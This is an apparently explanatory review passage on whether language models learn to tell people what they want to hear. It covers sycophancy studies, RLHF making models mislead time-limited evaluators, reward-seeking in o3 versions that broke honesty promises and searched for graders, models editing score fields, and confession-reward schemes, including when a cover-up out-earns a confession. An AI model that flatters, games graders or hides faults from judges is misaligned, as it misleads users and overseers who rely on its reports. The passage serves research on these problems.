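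Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 saved versions of models from 30 lineages, with most versions saved during pretraining. In each conversation, a user described a moral choice, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asked whether it was wrong or acceptable. Huang and Cai wrote the assistant's first verdict themselves, testing both verdicts, so that every model started from the same position. The user then disagreed, objected without naming an alternative, or made a neutral remark. They measured yielding as the increase in the probability that the model switched its verdict, relative to when the user made a neutral remark.

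In most lineages, the models already yielded to a stated opinion before post-training, which then raised or lowered the average amount of yielding by a median of 0.11. In OLMo 3 7B, yielding rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps when developers added instruction data to the later part of pretraining. In Apertus 8B, yielding stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. One K2-Horizon model yielded from the earliest version available.

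This seems to contradict the finding that base models stand by their answers in conversation. But Yao and colleagues challenged answers the models had reached themselves, while Huang and Cai challenged verdicts they had written for the models. A base model may be less likely to stand by a verdict it didn't reach. Pretraining data also matters, since it now often includes conversations and instructions.

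Post-training had a clearer effect on *which* questions a model yields on. For the released Tülu 3 8B, the version from its own preference stage predicted these questions well, removing 85% of the error that remained after accounting for how the model answers without pressure. A model with different post-training from the same base removed only 19%. On the story about the peanuts, a user's disagreement raised the chance of switching from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3, but only from 49% to 60% in Meta's own chat model, though both started from Llama 3.1 8B. If post-training taught models to predict people in general, we might expect models from one base to give in on similar questions. These differences don't rule out the rater explanation, since simulations of different raters could also differ, but they suggest that much depends on the details of each model's post-training.

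### Weighing the user against other sources

In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue for the second explanation. They gave two GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 questions that the models could answer, and added a claim supporting a plausible wrong option. The same claim changed the models' answers far more often when it came from an apparently credible source, such as an expert or a reference work, than when it came from the user, and its effect grew with the source's stated accuracy. When the user and a more reliable source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually followed the source, whereas a simple habit of agreeing with the user would have led them to follow the user.

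They also tested whether the audience matters. In one condition, the model read that the user would see its answer and might respond. In the other, it read that only an independent grader would see the answer. In both, it read that its score depended only on factual correctness. A model that tailors its answers to whoever judges them should stop following the user when only the grader sees the answer. But the user's false belief shifted the models' answers by similar amounts in both conditions, even though separate checks showed that the models understood who would see the answer.

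This test is the strongest evidence here against rater simulation, but it counts more against simulating the audience in the prompt than against simulating the raters from training. A model might have learned during training what its usual raters tend to believe, and keep answering for them whatever a prompt says about graders.

Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In two open models, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found 1,000 weights, out of billions, that contributed to giving in to the user, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general abilities barely changed, but the models also became less willing to accept claims from reliable sources, even when those claims would have corrected a mistake. A separate search that used only claims from reliable sources found about a third of the same weights. Repeating the original search with new examples found 70–85% of the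 original weights, so the overlap between the two kinds of search is large but far from complete.

The same connection appears between models. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 78% of the time. With a reliable source, the rates were 27% and 98%. A developer who chose the less sycophantic model would also get the one that ignores more good evidence.

If models treat users as evidence, they don't do it very well. Consider a four-option question and a source that is right with probability *p*, whose errors fall evenly on the three wrong options. By Bayes' rule, its claim should push a model toward the named option by

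ln( *p* / ((1 − *p*)/3) ).

A source that is right 80% of the time should push a model toward its answer by about 2.5, and one that guesses at random should not push at all. A source that is right only 5% of the time should push the model away from its answer, by −1.8. Yao and colleagues tested sources that are usually wrong, including a user who admits to getting these things wrong "almost every time". No model on any dataset moved away from the option a source named. Even the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which gives no information about which option is correct, had at least half the effect of a professor's statement. Part of what looks like trust in the user is therefore the effect of mentioning an answer.

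### Agreement without a rater's approval

The clearest evidence that sycophancy is a learned habit comes from an experiment in which nobody rewarded agreement. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often OLMo 3 7B, a model with public training data, abandoned a correct answer when the user pushed back. The rate rose from 12% after supervised fine-tuning to 32% after the preference stage, which makes a model more likely to write the "chosen" response in each pair and less likely to write the "rejected" one.

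But only 4% of the preference data consisted of longer conversations. A user corrected a fact in just 11 examples, and in none of them did the chosen response wrongly accept the correction. For about half of the data, no rater compared the responses. Instead, every chosen response came from a large model, Qwen3 32B, and every rejected one from a small model, Qwen3 0.6B. The large model is 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one.

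Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on responses from different pairs of models. The log of the ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variation in the students' own rates. With the original pair, this log ratio was ln 22.5 ≈ 3.1, and the student gave in 35% of the time. When they kept the same prompts and responses but swapped the labels, so that the small model's responses became the chosen ones, the log ratio became −3.1 and the student gave in only 0.6% of the time.

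Filtering out up to 60,000 of the most suspicious examples hardly reduced the students' sycophancy, which suggests that the signal is spread across the whole dataset. The students cannot have learned to agree by predicting raters who liked agreement, because the data contained no such raters. Ratings may still be the original source, since the large Qwen model must have become sycophantic somehow. But once one model is sycophantic, others can become so by training on its answers to unrelated questions.

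### Facts, opinions and the person asking

If sycophancy is a single habit of agreeing, it should work the same way whether the user is wrong about a fact or has an opinion. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* tested whether a probe trained on one kind of sycophancy could detect the other. In Gemma 3 12B, a probe trained on factual sycophancy reached an AUROC of 0.91 on opinions, close to the 0.93 of a probe trained on opinions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the factual probe reached only 0.61 on opinions, while the opinion probe reached 0.92. Steering the activations along one direction changed both behaviors about equally in Gemma, but steering transferred much less well between the two kinds in Llama.

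Gemma thus seems to have one general tendency to agree, while Llama seems to have at least two. This difference is hard to reconcile with a single explanation of sycophancy for all models. It also limits the evidence explanation to factual sycophancy, since Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent sign that the weights behind factual sycophancy also produce flattery or excessive validation of a user's moral views.

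Models can also become more sycophantic when they know something about the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a claim that called for correction, with or without a paragraph about the person making it. The paragraph raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 in GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. We would expect this pattern from a model that uses the profile to work out what the user wants to hear, and it is the result here that looks most like simulation. But a profile that fits the claim could also make the claim more believable, particularly if it concerns the user's own life. And even if this is simulation, the model is simulating its user, who may have nothing in common with the people who rated its training data.

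### How far this supports the human-simulator view

The data favor the explanation that models agree with factual claims in a prompt because they treat the user's word as evidence and give it too much weight. They favor a learned habit as the explanation for models giving in during a conversation. The idea that models simulate their raters has the least direct support of the three, although raters who reward agreement can strengthen both the habit and the excess weight on the user's word.

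Even the support for the evidence explanation is less damaging to the human-simulator view than it looks. A human simulator would trust a professor over a stranger because the person it simulates would, and a truthful reporter would do the same when it was unsure. The informative cases are therefore those in which the model firmly holds the right answer and follows the user anyway, which Yao and colleagues attribute to compliance. A simulator of competent raters would keep its answer in those cases, because a competent rater would not abandon a well-known fact just because someone asked "Are you sure?"

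Sycophancy also depends on the user having expressed an opinion. The SmartVault's owner asks where the diamond is without offering one, so a sycophantic model has nothing to agree with, but a human simulator would still answer falsely. A developer could therefore remove all sycophancy from a model and still have a human simulator, or find a very sycophantic model that reports the truth whenever nobody contradicts it.

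Sycophancy does establish a weaker premise of the human-simulator view, that training often produces models that know the right answer but give a different one to suit a person. Truth probes trained on other subjects barely detect this. Sycophancy also shows that a rule much cruder than simulation can produce this behavior. This is somewhat reassuring because a developer can detect a crude rule by having a user push back, but training still produced a rule other than honesty in a case where honesty was easy.

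To find out whether models simulate their raters, researchers would have to train a model on ratings from people who share a known misconception, while its users either say nothing about it or hold the opposite view. A model that simulates its raters would learn to repeat the misconception even to users who never mentioned it, while a model that tends to agree with users would repeat it only to those who already believed it.

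## Does reinforcement learning aim answers at the grader?

A model that learns from labels copies answers that somebody has already given. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The grader may be a person, a reward model that predicts people's ratings, or a program that runs tests. The grader doesn't need to be able to produce the best answer, so the model can become better at the task than its grader. The model can also learn to make mistakes that raters wouldn't make themselves and don't notice.

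In the simplest method, each answer *y* to a question *x* changes the model's parameters in proportion to

(*r* − *b*) · ∇ log π(*y* | *x*),

where *r* is the answer's score, *b* is the average score, and π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model gives this answer. Whether the answer is true affects the update only through *r*. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time, makes an obvious mistake 40% of the time and makes a convincing one 10% of the time. The grader gives 0 to obvious mistakes and 1 to everything else, so *b* starts at 0.6. Correct answers and convincing mistakes then both get a push of 0.4, and obvious mistakes get −0.6.

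If training removes the obvious mistakes and leaves the ratio of correct answers to convincing mistakes unchanged, the model ends up right 83% of the time. But the grader, which used to catch four in five mistakes, now catches none. If convincing mistakes are easier to produce than correct answers, the model may not become more accurate.

### Raters with a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 words and word fragments, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote Python programs to solve difficult coding problems. The researchers could check the evaluators' judgments in both tasks because several people working without a time limit had established the correct answers to the reading questions,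 and each coding problem had 34 tests on average.

They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the reading task with two reward models. One was trained on people's judgments of arguments about these passages, and the other on Chatbot Arena preferences. For programming, they had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded a different 7-billion-parameter model for passing the two simplest tests. Those test results were a fair substitute for a person's judgment, since their correlation with the evaluators' judgments was 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between evaluators (0.63).

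Then 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python judged answers from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, and earned more for correct judgments.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in answers approved | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
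| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the evaluators were not just facing different questions. After training with the task-specific reward, the evaluators were wrong more often than if they had guessed.

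Lack of effort doesn't explain this, since the students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. But the later programs were harder to read, and wrong ones could pass all of the three to five tests that a student wrote. In one pair of wrong programs, only the later one got past the evaluators, even though it passed 26.8% of the benchmark's own tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. On the reading task, the model already invented evidence before training. After training, the invented evidence was more believable, and the model's arguments no longer switched from defending one answer to defending the other.

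When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. The problem therefore came from the reward, not from reinforcement learning itself.

The experiment did not test whether the models represented the right answers internally. A small model that cannot solve a coding problem might learn to write programs that look right without representing either the solution or the evaluator's beliefs. The researchers tried a type of probe that had detected deliberately sabotaged code in another model with an AUROC of 0.993. On their own model it did little better than chance, which could mean either that the model didn't represent its programs as wrong or that the probe didn't transfer. The results therefore show that training on flawed approval can produce more convincing errors, but not whether the model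 had more accurate information that a truthful reporter could have reported.

Automatic graders also have blind spots. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes four controlled environments in which language models learned shortcuts, such as overstating the correctness of their answers or changing a score field they had access to. In some cases, the ordinary performance score stayed the same or improved as the shortcut became more common.

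### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can learn tricks that score well without any notion of a grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for the more specific trait of *reward-seeking*, which they define as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. As with the two reporters, good behavior in training can't show whether a model is reward-seeking, because a model that follows its developers and one that follows its grader act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

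The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs that put the two in conflict. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, the method that had made other models accept false claims. They avoided stating the beliefs in the prompt because a capable model might not believe them, or might recognize a test and do what it thinks the evaluator hopes to see. The same problem weakens the earlier finding that models paid little attention to a prompt saying that only an independent grader would see their answers.

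For each comparison, they trained two copies of a model on invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards some feature *f* of the model's code, such as double quotation marks, while users prefer the alternative. The other copy's documents reverse the preferences. None of the documents describe how AI models behave, so the copies can't simply imitate what they read. If *R*₁ is how often the first copy's code has the feature and *R*₂ is how often the second copy's does, the measure is

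Δ = ln(*R*₁/(1 − *R*₁)) − ln(*R*₂/(1 − *R*₂)).

A positive value means that the model sides with the grader.

Earlier attempts with a single authority had failed. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law required a certain coding style and adopted it, reasoning that the leadership must endorse the law. Giving the authorities opposing preferences prevents this inference. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, the users or the leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please.

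They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during one reinforcement learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, later versions favored the grader's preferences more strongly over those of users and over those of OpenAI's leadership. When the documents contrasted two other authorities, the gap changed comparatively little, which makes it less likely that later versions were just more responsive to documents of any kind. The trend varied in strength across evaluations, though, and the features were matters of style with no right answer.

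Another test is closer to truthful reporting. The model has made an explicit promise of honesty to a supervisor, and it has to break the promise to complete its task. The figures show how often it did so:

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise in the early version and multiplied them by almost 70 in the late version (Δ rises from about 0.7 to 4.2). In its written reasoning, the late version sometimes acknowledged the conflict with what its developers wanted and still chose to follow the grader. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than before, probably by drawing attention to honesty, so the difference between the columns is more informative than the rates themselves.

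Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. An unmodified gpt-oss-120b shifted its behavior toward the grader's preference by 33 percentage points on average, while a version trained to game coding tests shifted by 86 points.

These results may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate them by comparing versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, but did not find the effect. Perhaps Olmo's training was too short or too narrow to produce it, or perhaps the documents influenced this model's behavior less. Either way, training on rewards does not automatically produce reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues treat it as a property of a model in a particular setting, and they studied mainly coding, where they expected it to be strongest.

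### Why variety might favor reward-seeking

The o3 experiment shows a change over one run but doesn't explain it. To help explain such changes, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the pressures in training that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favors strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking.

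A related paper, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), borrows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Let *z* be 1 for answers with some trait and 0 for the rest. If training makes each answer more common in proportion to its reward *r*, the trait's share of all answers changes by

Cov(*r*, *z*) / mean(*r*).

The full equation has a second term for changes in the trait itself. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts include reasoning about the grader, and 70% of those succeed, compared with 50% of the others. Dividing the covariance (0.032) by the mean reward (0.54) shows that the share of attempts with such reasoning rises by about 6 points, to 26%. This can happen even if the reasoning didn't cause the success, since it might just be more common in careful attempts and spread along with the care.

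The paper's experiment tracked three internal features of a model during training on school math problems. A feature's initial correlation with reward helped predict whether it would strengthen or weaken, but the size and course of the change differed between features.

Training in varied environments can favor a general strategy over habits that each suit only one environment. Suppose training consists of 1,000 updates, and each update multiplies the weight of any strategy that works in that environment by 1.01. Suppose also that each habit starts with 1,000 times the weight of the general strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do that". If all the updates happen in one environment, the habit that suits it and the general strategy grow by the same factor, so the habit keeps its lead. If the updates are split evenly over ten environments, each with its own habit, each habit is reinforced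 100 times and grows 2.7-fold, while the general strategy is reinforced 1,000 times and grows about 21,000-fold. The general strategy ends up with nearly eight times the weight of any one habit.

*Physics of RL*, an earlier post, analyzes a toy model of this kind. With enough variety, reward-seeking reasoning dominates by the end of training, however rare it was at the start. The variety required grows roughly as a power of that initial rarity.

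But reporting what one knows is also a general strategy. It works in every environment whose grader recognizes the truth, and human text contains many examples of it, so it may start out far more common than reward-seeking. Training on varied environments therefore doesn't determine which of the two a model learns. Where the grader makes predictable mistakes, reward-seeking scores higher, as in the argument from label errors.

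Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motivations just as seriously, and that these carry different risks. A classic reward-seeker aims for a high score on the current task. A model could instead aim, for example, to do whatever leads training to preserve it, and the two would behave alike in most of training.

### Is a reward-seeker a human simulator?

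If a human grader approves any answer they believe, a reward-seeker and a human simulator often give the same answer. For example, if a fake screen fools the SmartVault's owner, both would say the diamond is safe.

If the owner plans to open the vault the next morning and score the answers then, a reward-seeker that knows about the inspection has a reason to report the theft. A human simulator would still say that the diamond is safe, because it goes only by the footage. A credible later check would thus make the reward-seeker honest, but only on questions that somebody will eventually be able to check.

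Unlike a human simulator, which only predicts what somebody already believes, a reward-seeker can also change the rater's mind, for example by inventing statistics. When Wen, Zhong and colleagues rewarded models for arguments as well as answers, the people who read those arguments accepted claims they might have rejected on their own.

Much of current training involves no person for the model to simulate. A coding model that learns to pass a unit test is learning about the test, which has no beliefs. Schoen, one of the researchers on the o3 project, writes that the "grader" in models' reasoning is not an actual person and doesn't seem to be any other human authority. In coding environments, models reason about a literal grader and search for it. Højmark and colleagues found that up to a third of samples from the o3 versions did this in evaluations designed to reveal reward-seeking.

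Models don't always state this reasoning. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which Claude Fable 5's unstated reasoning about graders increased during training. Steering the model's activations away from its representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward, so the model was using that representation. Such a model has the main component a reward-seeking reporter needs, just as models in the story experiments had the components for reporting other people's beliefs.

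The evidence for reward-seeking therefore supports part of the case for the human simulator. It shows that training can make a model's behavior depend more on its judge's preferences than on its developers' wishes. But the evidence is about style and promises to a supervisor, which are choices about what to do, so it doesn't show that the model answers factual questions by predicting what humans believe.

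Rewards can also encourage better behavior. In June 2026, OpenAI found that using reinforcement learning to reward beneficial traits in realistic scenarios improved models' results on dozens of benchmarks. The gains extended beyond the subjects used in training and lasted under adversarial pressure. We would expect this if the training made honesty itself more common. However, a reward-seeker would also behave well on a benchmark if it believed the benchmark rewarded good behavior. Only a test that changes this belief, like the one on o3, could distinguish between these explanations.

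### A separate reward for admitting faults

If models pursue reward, a developer could try to reward honesty directly. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this. The model does its task and receives the usual reward, then writes a "confession" about whether it broke instructions or took shortcuts. The confession receives a separate reward that depends only on its honesty.

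OpenAI argues that admitting a fault is the easiest way to earn this second reward, because the model only has to describe what it did. To hide the fault, it would have to invent a false account that holds up when a judge examines it. This is the computation argument for the direct translator, applied to the narrower subject of the model's own conduct.

The two rewards have to stay separate. In a January 2026 follow-up that Willison (2026) quotes, Barak, Wu and two colleagues at OpenAI compare the confession to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever it gained by misbehaving. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Let an accepted confession earn 1, let *c* be the chance that the judge catches a cover-up, let *e* be the chance that the judge wrongly rejects a true confession, and let *p* be the task reward a model loses by confessing. The expected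 rewards are then

honest confession: 1 − *e* − *p*

cover-up: 1 − *c*.

Honesty earns a higher reward only if *e* + *p* is less than *c*. Suppose the judge catches 10% of cover-ups (*c* = 0.1) and never rejects a true confession (*e* = 0). With a penalty of 0.3 for confessing (*p* = 0.3), a cover-up would earn 0.9 on average and a confession 0.7. OpenAI's design sets *p* to zero, so honesty earns more even with this weak judge.

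In *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Joglekar, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-5 Thinking in this way. When asked, the model disclosed ways its previous response had violated its instructions or policies. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept. It doesn't change the original answer, so a user who reads only that answer is no better informed, and the training may still fully reward a model's misbehavior.

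The calculation also implies that the argument should fail if the judge can't detect cover-ups at all. In that case *c* is zero, and the two strategies only tie, even if the judge has a perfect record on true confessions. Confessing then has an advantage only if it takes less effort than a cover-up, but a cover-up need not take any. "I followed all the instructions" is shorter than most confessions, and it needs no elaborate story unless the judge asks for details.

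A judge that gives credit for admissions whether or not they are true can also push models in the opposite direction, toward false confessions. *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* (Rosu and Wang, 2026) found evidence of this in a related task, where models were rewarded for investigating other models and reporting hidden misbehavior. Under the first two reward schemes, the auditors learned to make up alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better, but the auditors also had to practice on models with nothing to hide. When such cases made up half of the training, the auditors' score for avoiding false alarms held at 99.6, and their score for audit quality rose to 72.7, compared with 68.0 for a much larger model. Confession training would presumably need many cases with nothing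 to confess for the same reason.

A model also can't confess to something it doesn't represent as a fault. If the coding model in Wen, Zhong and colleagues' experiment had learned only a style that passes simple tests, it could honestly report that it had tried to solve the problem.

The condition on *e* fails in the SmartVault. If the reporter admits to a theft hidden by a fake screen, a judge who has only the footage may well mark the confession as false and accept a statement that nothing went wrong. Then *e* is close to 1 and *c* is close to 0, so the separate reward for honesty favors denying the theft. Confessions are most useful where a judge can verify the fault once somebody points it out, as with a skipped instruction or a rigged test.
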